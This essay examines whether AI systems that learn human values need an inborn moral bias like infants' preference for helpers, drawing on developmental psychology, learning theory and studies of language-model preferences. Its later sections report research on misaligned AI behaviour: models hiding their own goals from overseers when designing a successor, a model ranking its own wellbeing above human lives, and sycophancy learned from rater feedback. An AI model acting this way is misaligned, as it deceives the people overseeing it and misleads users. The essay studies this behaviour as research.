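In his doctoral thesis on the same model, *Using Motion and Internal Supervision in Object Recognition*, Harari (2012) reports that the hand detector improves rapidly in the first few rounds. It performs nearly as well as a detector trained on the same videos with full labels.

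The program also uses mover events to learn to tell where people are looking. People usually look at an object just before they touch it, so at each mover event the program pairs an image of the person's face with the direction from the face to the point of contact. After enough pairs, it can estimate the gaze of someone new almost as accurately as adults can under similar conditions.

A less specific cue would not have worked, because when the researchers collected everything that moved, only a small share of the images showed hands. Harari also tried a detector that learned from a first-person view of one's own hands, as a baby might, but it did worse and failed to recognise hands handling objects. Besides the mover cue, the program could already detect motion and track things, and it used a ready-made face detector to learn gaze.

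A rolling ball that knocks over a skittle would also trigger the cue, so the cue is not a concept of a hand. It only has to pick out hands often enough for babies to learn the concept from there, and something similar may be true of helping. Babies might have a built-in liking for characters that move in step with others, or for whoever is around when someone looks happy. Critics of the hill experiment treat such cues as confounds, which they are if the question is whether a six-month-old understands helping. But a cue that accompanies real helping in everyday life could also be what helps babies start learning the concept.

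This analogy has an important gap, because the program learns to recognise hands but not to value them. To produce a value, the cue would have to come with a reward. Shard theory, which Quintin Pope and Alex Turner developed in 2022, is one attempt to explain how that might work. The Center for Human-Compatible AI's *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022) gives the example of someone whose reward system responds when a friend smiles. The brain strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, such as the decision to spend time with the friend. Later, the friend's presence is enough to prompt the same decision. The response to smiles is built in, and the person comes to value the friendship through experience.

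### What a genome can specify

Whatever is innate has to get into the brain by way of the genes, and there is a limit on how much they can hold. The human genome has about 3 billion base pairs. Each is one of four kinds, so it carries at most 2 bits:

3 × 10⁹ × 2 = 6 × 10⁹ bits, or about 750 megabytes.

The brain has roughly 10¹¹ neurons and 10¹⁴ connections. Picking out the target of one connection from 10¹¹ neurons takes log₂(10¹¹) ≈ 37 bits, so a full list of connections would take

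10¹⁴ × 37 = 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits.

Specifying every connection in a human brain would take about 600,000 times as much information as the genome can hold. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador calls this mismatch the genomic bottleneck. Genes must therefore contain compact rules for growing a brain, and experience has to supply much of the detail.

The genome has room for some moral content. Its 750 megabytes would hold several hundred long novels as plain text. Genes have many other functions, but a preference for helpers might need only a tiny fraction of that space. No one believes that evolution wired the brain connection by connection for every moral situation, and the genome is too small for that.

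Turner's argument in *Human values and biases are inaccessible to the genome* (2022) is about what genes can access in the brain, rather than how much information they can hold. He imagines engineers who want an AI to value trees. The AI will learn some concept of a tree, but nobody knows before training which of its internal numbers will represent it, so the engineers can't write code in advance that checks whether the AI is thinking about trees. Turner thinks the same problem applies to genes. A child learns what death or cheating is, but where the concept ends up in the brain isn't fixed in advance, so genes can't contain instructions for a circuit that detects the thought of death and makes the child afraid.

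Unlike learned concepts, raw sensation arrives at predictable places, so genes could connect a crude detector for cute faces to cells in the retina and have it trigger a reward. Turner infers that the inborn machinery is mostly simple, and that values grow from it through learning. If he is right, the plausible candidates for what is built in are attention biases, rewards and learning rules. A built-in approval of helping is much less likely, because genes would first have to locate the concept of helping in the brain.

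Defenders of the moral core can reply that the concept of helping may be innate. If it develops in a predictable place in the brain, the genes can connect it to a liking. Turner considers a version of this idea, in which everybody's concept of a person forms in the same position relative to other parts of the brain. He answers that people born blind care about other people even though their functional areas develop very differently, so a circuit connected to the usual place would miss the concept.

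*The heritability of human values* objects to shard theory on other grounds. It cites findings that genetic differences affect the structure and function of all areas of the brain, which seems to contradict the idea that the cortex starts out more or less random. But a trait can be heritable without genes specifying it directly. Chess skill, for example, could run in families through memory or patience, even though no one is born knowing how the pieces move. A commenter on the essay similarly argues that the genome may set up the large-scale wiring, and so bias each region toward learning certain patterns, but the brain still has to learn them.

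Several commenters on Turner's essay thought that evolution had found ways around the problem. One cited imprinting, in which a simple inborn circuit picks out roughly the right thing at the right age and a learned concept then takes over. A duckling that follows the first large moving object it sees will usually be following its mother. Another suggested that genes could set goals through bodily signals such as hunger, which animals regulated long before they had complex brains. Turner first put the chance that genes access several interesting mental events at under 4%, then revised it to 8% and finally to 3%. That seems reasonable for direct access to a learned concept such as cheating, but imprinting doesn't require such access. It is much like the mover cue, and it could give a child a bias toward helpers that only roughly tracks helping.

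### Do babies' choices predict how children turn out?

If human values depend on an early bias toward helpers, babies with less of it might grow into children who care less about others. Tan, Mikami and Hamlin (2018), in *Do infant sociomoral evaluation and action studies predict preschool social and behavioral adjustment?*, looked for such a link in 63 children who had each completed at least two relevant studies in Hamlin's laboratory, at an average age of 12 months. Each child received a score between −1 and 1, which rose when the baby had favoured the prosocial option and fell when it hadn't. A choice counted for more if most babies in that study had favoured the prosocial option. When the children were about four, their parents filled in questionnaires. The most relevant one measured callous-unemotional traits, with items such as not caring who the child hurts to get what they want.

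The correlation between the infant score and these traits was −0.09, indistinguishable from zero. A significant association appeared only in a regression that controlled for other factors and allowed the association to differ between boys and girls (coefficient −0.48, p = 0.047). Because the researchers coded boys as 0 and girls as 1, that coefficient describes the boys, and there were only 23 of them. Without the term for gender differences, the coefficient was −0.21 and not significant. The infant score had no reliable association with results from the other three questionnaires.

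Tan and colleagues also ran the analysis with two more boys, whose parents had reported autism diagnoses. The correlation then strengthened to −0.25 and became just significant (p = 0.049), so the result depends heavily on two children. Woo and colleagues cite the study as a sign that babies' responses may have long-term implications, which is a generous reading. A sample this size would probably have revealed a strong link, but could easily have missed a weak one.

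The evidence for links at a single age looks somewhat better. For example, fifteen-month-olds who looked longer at unfair distributions were more likely to share an attractive toy. But neither kind of correlation would give premise (2) much support. A link between ages one and four could reflect the influence of the same parents at both ages, and a baby who is good at paying attention may do well on both occasions. Above all, we can learn little about a child who has none of the bias by comparing children who have more of it with children who have less.

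### What premise (2) would need

Premise (2) is true if there is a moral core and nothing else could serve its function. Hamlin's 2013 version comes closest to this, since she suggests that the core stays essentially intact throughout life and constrains what later experience can do. But she is describing how moral development normally goes, and there may be other routes, just as some babies learn to walk without crawling first. Woo and colleagues claim even less in their more cautious definition.

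On Benton and Lapan's account, the premise as worded is false because babies learn to prefer helpers. Constructivists can also reject the premise, whether or not the preference is innate. Turner's argument, if it succeeds, also counts against the premise.

All these accounts are compatible with the weaker premise that human values depend on some unlearned social bias, such as an interest in people or discomfort at their distress. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes has a similar theory of innate social drives. This premise is quite likely true, and considerably more likely than the original. Under it, AI designers would look for a counterpart to a baby's pleasure in company and could leave the preference for helpers to be learned. Whatever they copied couldn't depend on seeing a smile, since children born blind also grow up to care about other people.

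## Why every value learner needs some prior, and how little that settles

Premise (3) is that an AI learner of human values needs whatever human value acquisition needs. It is a mathematical fact that no learner, child or machine, can get from examples to a general conclusion without some prior. This seems to support the premise, but it applies to all learning, whether about values or about which mushrooms are edible, so it can't show on its own that a value learner needs a moral prior, let alone an unlearned preference for helpers.

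### Why data alone never generalise

Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning*, explain the problem with bowls of oatmeal. Each bowl is hot or cold, bright or dull, and smelly or not, which makes eight kinds, and each kind is either tasty or nasty. Suppose a learner has tried six kinds and all were nasty. The other two could both be tasty, both be nasty, or be one of each in either order, and all four possibilities fit the first six bowls perfectly. Most people would bet on nasty because that continues the pattern, but they bring that preference with them, since nothing in the six bowls favours continuing it.

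The computer scientist Tom Mitchell made the general point in *The Need for Biases in Learning Generalizations* (1980). He used "bias" for any basis for choosing one generalisation over another, apart from consistency with the examples. A learner without bias would have to keep every possibility that fits the examples, and for each untried bowl, exactly half of those possibilities make it tasty. It could remember the bowls it had tried but would have no basis for predicting whether any other was tasty.

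Wolpert (1996), in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*, proved a result that sounds more drastic, one of the "no-free-lunch theorems". In a simple version, there are m possible cases, each with a yes-or-no label. A learning algorithm is any rule that turns a set of n labelled examples into predictions for all the other cases. Its error is the share of those other cases that it gets wrong. If every possible labelling of the cases is equally likely, then for every algorithm and every n smaller than m,

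expected error on unseen cases = 1/2.

We can check this with the oatmeal. Whatever the learner predicts about the two untried kinds, it is right about both in one of the four possible worlds, right about only one in two worlds, and wrong about both in the last. Its average error is (0 + ½ + ½ + 1)/4 = ½. A learner that concludes from six nasty bowls that the next must be delicious has the same average error.

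Wolpert's favourite example is cross-validation, in which a scientist tries several algorithms on data held back from training and keeps the one that predicts best. Another scientist might keep the one that predicts worst. Under the theorem's averaging, both do equally well on new cases.

This result depends mostly on the averaging, because treating all labellings as equally likely means assuming that the bowls already tried carry no information about the rest. Sterkenburg and Grünwald, following earlier critics, point out that this amounts to assuming a world in which learning is impossible, so it is no surprise that no algorithm does well there. In *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (Wolpert, 2020), Wolpert describes the uniform distribution as a tool for proving things about other distributions, and he doesn't claim that it matches the real world. He also warns that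 pointing out that the real world has patterns isn't enough to justify an algorithm, because its user has to argue that its prior suits those particular patterns.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald prefer a weaker statement that doesn't need the averaging. For any algorithm whose only input is data, there is some situation in which it does badly and another algorithm does well, so no such algorithm is good at learning everything that can be learned.

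The weaker statement is enough to show that every value learner has some prior, but it leaves open almost everything about what that prior is. A mild preference for simple patterns counts as a prior. A language model's architecture and learning rule already favour some patterns over others before pretraining starts, and neither contains anything about helping. The theorem also doesn't settle whether a prior is innate or, like the doctor's, learned.

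### Inferring goals from behaviour

A learner can taste oatmeal, but it can't observe what somebody values. Inverse reinforcement learning is the attempt to work backwards from an agent's behaviour to the reward function behind it. Suppose an observer knows the agent's whole policy π, meaning what the agent would do in every situation s. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, characterised all the reward functions for which a given policy is optimal. Stated simply, a reward function R fits if

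Q(s, π(s)) ≥ Q(s, a) for every situation s and every action a,

where Q(s, a) is the total reward, according to R, that the agent can expect if it takes action a now and follows its policy afterwards. In other words, the agent could never do better by acting differently.

Many reward functions pass this test. A reward of zero for everything always passes, because it makes every action equally good. To choose among the candidates, Ng and Russell suggested favouring rewards under which the observed policy beats the alternatives by as much as possible. That preference is a prior, because it doesn't come from the observed behaviour.

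Some of the ambiguity is harmless, because doubling every reward or adding the same amount to each doesn't change which actions are best. More varied observations remove some of it. A woman who walks to work through the park may like the park or may just want the shortest route, and an observer can find out which when her office moves. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, show that for one class of agents, an observer who sees behaviour in sufficiently different environments can recover the reward up to a constant. These agents usually take the better action but choose with some randomness, following a mathematical rule that the observer has to know.

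In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) study how much it matters if the observer is wrong about how behaviour depends on reward. For each of the standard models of this dependence, they work out how much ambiguity about the reward remains and how far a real agent can depart from the model before the inferred reward goes wrong.

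Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, start from an observer who doesn't know how the agent chooses at all. They describe an agent by two things: a reward function R and a planner p, which turns the reward function into a policy. The planner contains all the agent's good sense, bad habits and blind spots. The observer knows only the result,

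p(R) = π,

and has to recover both p and R. This is like trying to work out two numbers from their sum. Any reward function at all is possible, because there is always some planner that would turn it into the observed behaviour. (A planner that produces π whatever the reward will do.) This remains true even if the observer can already predict everything the agent will ever do, so further observation can't help.

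The usual remedy for having too many explanations is to prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. They then define the reverse of a planner, −p, as one that treats every reward function as if it were its opposite. It follows that

(−p)(−R) = p(R) = π.

Any behavior that can be explained by an agent wanting something and pursuing it in a certain way can also be explained by the agent wanting the exact opposite and getting everything backwards. Written as a program, the second explanation needs only a couple of extra minus signs, so we can't use simplicity to choose between them.

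Simplicity may even favour the wrong explanation. One of the shortest explanations is that the agent has no goals and just does whatever it does. A realistic account of human goals and failings would be much longer, because it would have to specify, for example, how much an irrelevant number sways what people will pay for wine and why it sways them more for chocolate. This part of the argument is mostly qualitative, as the paper acknowledges. The whole result also assumes a "reasonable" programming language, because someone could invent a language in which the right answer is the shortest program. There is no settled definition of "reasonable", but a language would have to be rather strange for two minus signs to add much to a program's length.

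### A thousand pushes up the hill

Suppose, for example, that an observer in the hill paradigm sees the Helper push the Climber up the hill and considers three explanations. The Helper may want the Climber to succeed and act sensibly. It may want the Climber to fail but always do the opposite of what would serve its goal. Or it may have no goal and push by habit. The observer gives these explanations starting probabilities of 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05, respectively.

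By Bayes' rule, the new probability of each explanation is proportional to its starting probability times the probability it gave to what the observer saw. All three explanations predict a push every time. After a thousand more pushes, the probability that the Helper is well-meaning and sensible is therefore

(0.90 × 1¹⁰⁰⁰) / (0.90 × 1¹⁰⁰⁰ + 0.05 × 1¹⁰⁰⁰ + 0.05 × 1¹⁰⁰⁰) = 0.90.

| Explanation | Before | After 1,000 pushes |
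| --- | --- | --- |
| Wants the Climber to succeed, acts sensibly | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Wants the Climber to fail, acts perversely | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Has no goal, pushes by habit | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Allowing for occasional slips makes no difference. If each explanation predicts a push 99% of the time, the probability of 1,000 pushes in a row falls from 1 to 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.00004, under every explanation, so the factor cancels when they are compared.

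A different scene would be more informative than a repeat of the same one. Suppose the Climber now wants to get down the hill, and the Helper pushes it down. That rules out a habit of pushing upwards, and the probabilities of the sensible and perverse explanations rise to about 0.947 and 0.053. But the sensible explanation is still 18 times as likely as the perverse one. No scene can change that ratio, because a perverse puppet that wants the Climber to fail does the same thing as a sensible one that wants it to succeed. Even the habit can survive if the observer redefines it to cover both scenes.

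Babies apparently get past this. The ten-month-olds in Hamlin's experiment with the Lifters, for example, seem to have assumed that the puppet grasped the toy it wanted. Armstrong and Mindermann call these "normative assumptions" and conclude that people must share them and can't have learned them from observation alone.

If that is right, it supports nativism, but about a different prior. The expectation that agents usually do what gets them what they want separates the sensible Helper from the perverse one. A baby needs the same expectation to recognise the Hinderer as a hinderer. Without it, a baby born liking helpers would not know which block to like. So the result supports an unlearned conceptual framework for agents and goals, but gives almost no support to unlearned approval of helping.

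AI developers already build in a crude version of this expectation. When they fit a reward model to people's choices, they use a formula based on the assumption that people more often pick the response they value more. The recorded choices would fit equally well if the sign of every score were reversed and people were assumed to tend to pick what they value less. Developers rule out that reading by how they write the formula. But their assumption is too generous, because people also make the same mistakes repeatedly. If tired raters keep choosing the longer answer without reading it, the reward model will treat length as something they value.

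### Is children's moral input too poor?

The formal results apply to every possible learner. Some philosophers and psychologists argue specifically about children, claiming that what children see and hear contains too little information to explain the moral distinctions they come to draw. This argument is modeled on Noam Chomsky's argument about grammar, which linguists call the poverty of the stimulus.

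The legal scholar John Mikhail is its best-known defender in the moral case. Most people think it acceptable to divert a runaway trolley away from five people and towards one, but not to push a man into its path to stop it. Few can say what principle separates the two, and it is hard to imagine their parents teaching it to them. Mikhail also cites evidence that three- and four-year-olds use a person's intention to distinguish acts with the same result. The philosopher Susan Dwyer makes a similar argument from rules. Young children treat hitting as wrong even where no rule forbids it, but don't think this about talking out of turn. Yet parents scold them for both, often in much the same tone. Mikhail and Dwyer infer that children bring some moral structure to their learning.

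Kleiman-Weiner, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2017), in *Learning a commonsense moral theory*, accept that children rarely hear explicit instructions about abstract principles. Children mostly see adults make particular decisions about particular people, and these decisions only roughly reflect the adults' principles. But the gap between this evidence and what children learn may be smaller than it looks, because a good statistical learner can learn a lot from a few examples.

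Shaun Nichols and colleagues argue this in *Rational Learners and Moral Rules* (2016). Suppose a child at a new nursery hears a teacher tell off five children, each for putting a toy on the window sill. The rule might forbid putting toys there. Or it might forbid letting toys be there, in which case a child who walks past someone else's toy breaks it too. All five examples fit both rules. But if the wider rule were in force, and teachers told children off equally often for putting and for leaving, the chance of hearing only about putting would be

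(1/2)⁵ = 1/32.

Under the narrow rule, that probability would be 1. A child who first thought the two rules equally likely should now be about 97% confident in the narrow one. Without being told, she has inferred that leaving a toy is allowed, because no one has been told off for it. Statisticians call this the size principle. Examples that fit several hypotheses favour the one that covers the least.

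Nichols and colleagues tested whether people reason like this by showing adults sample violations of unfamiliar rules. When every sample showed someone causing a result, the adults tended to think the rule didn't cover someone who merely let the result stand. When the samples included a case of letting it stand, they inferred that the rule covered both. The researchers also examined recordings of parents talking to young children and found that nearly all the prohibitions were about doing things. If so, children hear the kind of evidence that would lead them to distinguish doing from allowing.

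This is a good reply to the claim that such distinctions must be innate, but the experiment has limits. Adults already know many rules and what rules are usually like, so their success doesn't show that a three-year-old could do the same. The distinction between doing and allowing also isn't the one that matters most in the trolley cases, where the permitted and forbidden choices are both actions.

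The size principle needs a prior as well. If all five tellings-off happen on a Tuesday, the evidence favours an even narrower rule, against putting toys on the sill on Tuesdays. In a nursery that opens five days a week, that rule predicts the evidence 5⁵ = 3,125 times better than the general one. Children don't draw this conclusion, so they must start with a strong bias against Tuesday rules. They also have to be able to distinguish doing from allowing. But children need much the same biases and concepts to learn a board game or the meaning of "cup", so none of them are specifically moral.

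### How a learner can acquire a prior

Learners can also improve their priors with experience. A child who has worked out what people around her generally care about can make a better first guess about the next person she meets. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues built a mathematical model of how this could happen.

The model begins with how much people care about one another. Person i has some level of welfare, Rᵢ, and her choices reflect a mixture of her own welfare and other people's:

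Uᵢ = (1 − γᵢ) Rᵢ + γᵢ Σⱼ αᵢⱼ Rⱼ.

If γᵢ is 0, she cares only about herself. The number αᵢⱼ is how much weight she gives to person j. A child couldn't learn a separate αᵢⱼ for every pair of people in the world, so the model derives these weights from a few principles:

αᵢⱼ = φᵢⱼ + Σₚ wᵢᵖ fᵖ(i, j).

Here fᵖ(i, j) is 1 if the two people stand in a certain relationship and 0 if they don't. The relationships include being kin, belonging to the same group, returning each other's favours, belonging to a wider circle of cooperators, and both being people. The weight wᵢᵖ is how much that relationship matters to person i, and φᵢⱼ is any feeling she has for j in particular. Suppose a woman gives kinship a weight of 0.3, shared group 0.1 and common humanity 0.1. Her brother then counts for 0.5 and a foreign stranger for 0.1. A child who has learned these three weights can predict how she will treat a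 cousin the child has never seen.

The child infers the weights from people's choices, such as whether someone gives up a little so that another person gains a lot. The model assumes that people usually choose what their weights favour, with some randomness. It therefore avoids the problem of the perverse puppet as the reward model's formula does, by assuming that nobody is perverse.

The prior enters at the next level up. The model treats the weights of people in the same group as scattered around a group average, which the child doesn't know and has to infer at the same time as the individuals' weights. A simplified case shows why this helps. Suppose a child arrives in a village where either 80% of the people share with strangers or only 20% do, and she thinks these equally likely. She expects any given villager to share with probability 0.5. She then sees four villagers share and one refuse.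 The odds in favour of the sharing village become

(0.8/0.2)⁴ × (0.2/0.8) = 64 to 1,

and she now expects the sixth villager to share with probability 0.79. She has a strong prior about someone who hasn't done anything yet, and she wasn't born with it.

Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues tested the full model on a simulated society of 20 people in two groups. The learner was given 500, 1,000 or 2,000 choices, mostly made by its relatives and its own group. It quickly inferred what those people cared about, but its estimates for the other group remained quite uncertain. The simulations show that this kind of learning is possible, but not that children do it.

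So far the simulated child has learned only what other people value. It forms its own values by shifting its weights toward those of the people it cares about, and more so for those it cares about more. At first that person is a caregiver, to whom the child has a special attachment φ. If the caregiver gives weight to the group, the child comes to do so too, and then begins to learn from the group's other members. The child can also change its weights to fit its own feelings. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues give the example of Huckleberry Finn, who grows fond of Jim, a runaway slave, and revises principles that had given him no weight.

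In this model, a child who started out caring about nobody would never acquire any values from others, even if it worked out everyone's weights perfectly, because the pull towards each person's values is proportional to how much the child cares about that person. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues therefore treat the inclination to give others' welfare some weight as part of a universal human core that children don't have to infer. This fits the weaker version of premise (2), on which human values depend on some unlearned social bias, but it doesn't require a preference for helpers. Nor does caring about others ensure that the child learns good values, since it picks up the values of whoever it is attached to, good or bad.

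The paper suggests that machines could learn values in the same way, starting with broad principles and learning from the people around them how to weight those principles. According to the paper, a machine with too little built-in structure learns slowly and copes badly with new people and situations, but one with too much may be unable to represent the variety of moral views that people hold.

### When the starting point matters

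Enough evidence can correct a wrong prior about the window sill, but no amount of watching makes up for the wrong prior about the Helper. Suppose a child starts out thinking that the wider rule about toys is a thousand times as likely as the narrow one. Each telling-off for putting a toy on the sill doubles the odds in favour of the narrow rule. Ten of them multiply the odds by 1,024, so she then thinks the two rules about equally likely. After twenty, she is as confident of the narrow rule as she once was of the wider one. Learners with very different priors can end up agreeing if they see enough evidence that bears on the question. A machine with millions of examples might therefore do without a prior that a child needs because she gets only a few.

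Premise (3) is plausible only for cases like the Helper's. Its supporters would have to show that a bias towards helpers does something for children that no quantity of data could do for a machine. The formal results don't show this. They identify one thing that observation can't supply, an assumption about how behaviour relates to goals, and a designer can write that down without deciding whether helping is good. The model of moral learning adds a second candidate, some initial concern for others, but this is a claim about how children come to adopt values, and training might lead a machine to adopt them in a different way.

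Every value learner needs some prior, but an innate moral prior is only one of many that could meet that need. Even when a learner does need a moral prior, that prior need not be innate. A language model is trained on text containing an enormous amount of human judgment before it is trained on feedback, so it begins the feedback stage with priors about helping and hindering that no designer wrote.

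## What human text and feedback already carry

Premise (4) is that text and feedback do not supply the bias toward helpers. One objection is that if people have an evolved bias toward helpers, it presumably affected both the text they wrote and the feedback they gave.

Fear of snakes is a simpler case, and in humans it probably has some evolved component. A language model has nothing to fear from snakes, but it is far more likely to continue "She lifted the log, saw a snake and" with "screamed" than with "yawned", because people who fear snakes wrote the stories it was trained on. Learning such patterns from text may be enough to make premise (4) false. If the text already leads a system to side with helpers, a designer who wants that result doesn't need to copy whatever makes a baby do so.

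Pretraining and feedback could carry different parts of the pattern, because writers record what they think is worth telling a reader, while raters react to whatever the model outputs, including things nobody would bother to write about.

### Moral judgments in pretrained models

An early attempt to find such patterns used BERT, a language model that Google had trained mostly on English books and Wikipedia, without any human feedback. BERT turns a sentence into a long list of numbers, which works like a set of coordinates. Schramowski, Turan and colleagues (2021), in *Large Pre-trained Language Models Contain Human-like Biases*, put verbs such as "steal", "lie", "love" and "help" into questions such as "Should I lie?" and looked at where BERT placed them. They then used a standard method, principal component analysis, to find the direction in which these points were most spread out. If m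 is that direction and u is the position of a new phrase, the phrase's moral score is

score = u · m,

or how far along the direction the phrase lies. They scaled the scores so that "kill people" got −1.

The direction roughly matched human opinion, even though the method uses no labels for good and bad and could have separated common verbs from rare ones instead. When 29 students and 234 people online answered the same questions with yes or no, their answers correlated with BERT's scores at 0.78 and 0.79.

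| Phrase | BERT | Students | People online |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Helping | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| Helping a thief | −0.2 | −0.7 | −0.6 |
| Helping old people | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Harming strangers | −1.0 | −1.0 | −0.6 |
| Killing time | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Killing people | −1.0 | −1.0 | −0.8 |
| Eating meat | −0.6 | 0.0 | 0.8 |

The scores depend on more than the verb, since killing time scores well and helping a thief scores badly. But BERT also rates eating meat as low as stealing, and puts helping old people barely above neutral.

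The result depended partly on the choice of verbs. When Schramowski and colleagues picked verbs at random, the scores correlated only moderately with people's answers, or not at all. They also used a version of BERT with extra training in comparing the meanings of sentences, so the result may not be due to pretraining alone. Still, BERT had learned something about what people approve of, including that they approve of helping.

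Researchers have since found much more organised preferences in larger models. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, had 23 models choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property". They then tried to explain each model's choices by giving every outcome an average utility μ and a variance σ², so that

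P(model picks x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) ).

The function Φ turns the gap in utility between two outcomes into a probability. With no gap, the model picks each outcome half the time. When the gap equals the square root in the denominator, the model picks the outcome with higher utility about 84% of the time. If a model chose haphazardly, no set of utilities would predict its choices well. Utilities predicted the choices of larger models better than those of smaller ones. The largest models also almost never had circular preferences, such as picking the parrot over a bicycle, the bicycle over a kettle and the kettle over the parrot.

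Larger models also had more similar utilities. Mazeika and colleagues plausibly suggest that overlapping pretraining text is the cause, but they didn't test this. Developers also use similar feedback, and some train on the output of other companies' models.

Some of these preferences do not seem to come from human kindness, and few of the people who wrote the training text would have shared them. GPT-4o's choices implied that one Japanese life was worth about ten American lives, and that its own wellbeing mattered more than that of a middle-class American.

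Such precise figures deserve little trust. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that relabelling "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)" could change a model's moral judgments. Mazeika and colleagues had checked for sensitivity to such details, but not to the task the model was doing. Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, therefore gave five models the same choices while they wrote a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, or with no task at all. The models still ranked the 50 outcomes in broadly the same order, but the rates at which they traded one outcome for another shifted by a median factor of 2.47. A shift of that size would change a rate of ten lives for one to about four for one, or 25 for one.

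A stable broad ordering with unstable details is roughly what one would expect from a model that had learned to predict many different writers. They mostly agree that a death is worse than a lost parrot, and disagree about nearly everything finer. (Whether a model acts on its preferences is a further question. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, found that models did no better work when success would bring about an outcome they had ranked highly.)

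### Changing what a model reads

Studies of finished models can't show which part of the training produced a preference. Finding that out requires training several models on different text and keeping everything else the same. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) did this with text about AI, to test whether models behave badly partly because their training text includes so many stories and articles about AI systems behaving badly.

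They compared four models, each with 6.9 billion parameters and trained on about 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). The first was trained on ordinary web text. The second was trained on web text with most discussion of AI filtered out, which removed about 9% of the documents. The third and fourth were trained on ordinary text plus about 1% invented documents, in which AI systems in high-stakes situations did the wrong thing (third model) or the right thing (fourth model).

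The researchers then told each model that it was an AI assistant and gave it thousands of situations with two possible actions. The misaligned action would always serve almost any goal the system might have. For example, a system designing its successor could pass on the goals its developers had specified, or pass on its own goals and hide this from the people checking. Some of the invented documents described situations like those in one set of questions. The other set had no matching documents, to test whether any effect carried over.

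| What the model read | Misaligned choices, matching questions | Misaligned choices, other questions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary text plus AI behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary text plus AI behaving well | 9% | 6% |

The good examples had a large effect for 1% of the text, and the effect lasted after all four models went through the same supervised fine-tuning and training on preferred responses. With an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on ordinary text still chose the misaligned action 34% of the time on the matching questions, compared with 9% for the model trained with the good examples.

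After the later training, the model that had read the bad examples made fewer misaligned choices than the one that had read ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that later training may more easily remove bad behavior that the model has seen often. Whatever the reason, a model doesn't simply copy the average of what it reads. The experiment used small models, and the researchers had the budget for only one training run for each kind of text, so chance could explain some of the smaller differences.

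The model trained on very little text about AI is the most interesting one for premise (4). Guessing would have produced 50% misaligned choices, but this model made only 31% and 22%. It can't have learned much of that from stories about well-behaved AI systems. The obvious alternative is that it learned from ordinary writing about people, in which secretly serving oneself while deceiving one's employer is usually wrong. That is close to what premise (4) denies. The evidence isn't conclusive, because another AI model wrote the questions and their wording may have given away the right answer.

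### What raters add

Feedback acts on whatever pretraining has produced. The penalty for moving too far from the earlier model makes this precise. If training works perfectly, the final model is

P(after) = P(before) × e^(β × r) / Z,

where r is a response's score from the reward model, β is how strongly training follows the scores, and Z makes the probabilities add up to one. Feedback therefore multiplies the odds that were already there.

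Suppose we ask two models to name the greatest thing in the world in one word. One outputs "love" three times as often as "freedom", and the other outputs "freedom" three times as often as "love". Raters slightly prefer "freedom", which scores one point more, and β is 1. Training multiplies the odds of "freedom" by e, or about 2.7, in both models. The first model now gives the two answers about equally often, while the second outputs "freedom" about eight times as often as "love". The odds in the two models still differ by a factor of nine, as they did before the feedback.

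This calculation assumes that both models get the same scores, but the scores can differ too. Developers usually make a reward model by retraining a language model, so it has its own pretraining history. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, examined ten leading reward models built on Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. They had each model score every word and word fragment in its vocabulary as an answer to questions like the one above. In one pair, trained by the same developer on the same human preferences, the Gemma-based model gave its highest scores to versions of "Love" and the Llama-based one to versions of "Freedom".

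The same difference appeared across the ten models. Those built on Llama ranked words about success and ability relatively higher, while those built on Gemma ranked words about love, family and friendship relatively higher. Christian and colleagues then trained reward models themselves, with identical data and settings. With about 77,000 comparisons, the gap narrowed over the first third of training and then stopped narrowing. With more than about 100,000 comparisons, the gap between Llama and Gemma mostly disappeared, but models built on a third family, Qwen, still differed from both.

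This is a problem for the hope that raters can correct whatever pretraining gets wrong, but it is also a problem for premise (4). Llama and Gemma differ in emphasis, but both present friendship as good. Even the Llama-based models' top ten answers included, on average, 3.7 words about love and friendship and 2.3 about success and freedom. Both families learned from human text and ended up with some concern for other people.

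Feedback can also carry judgments that people never write down. A rater who winces at a cruel reply can mark it down without explaining why. But raters who keep choosing helpful responses train the model to behave like the Helper. This isn't the same as training it to prefer helpers when it watches others, which is the preference babies show when they reach for a block. For many purposes, helpful behavior is what the developers wanted.

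The trouble is that raters like other things as well, such as being agreed with. Suppose that when two responses are equally good, raters pick the one that agrees with them 60% of the time. The reward model then learns to give agreement an extra ln(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.41 points. If the language model started out agreeing half the time and β is 5, its odds of agreeing become

e^(5 × 0.41) ≈ 7.6 to 1,

or 88%. Training has turned a mild weakness for agreement into a strong habit, which AI researchers call sycophancy.

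Human feedback can teach AI models to flatter. In 2023, Mrinank Sharma and colleagues found sycophancy in five leading AI assistants. In a set of human comparisons between responses, agreement with the user's views was one of the best predictors of which response people chose. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because the model had become excessively flattering. The company said that a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed. The wish for agreement may have evolved about as early as the dislike of hinderers. If so, sycophancy also comes from an evolved bias, which training passes on in the same way as approval of kindness.

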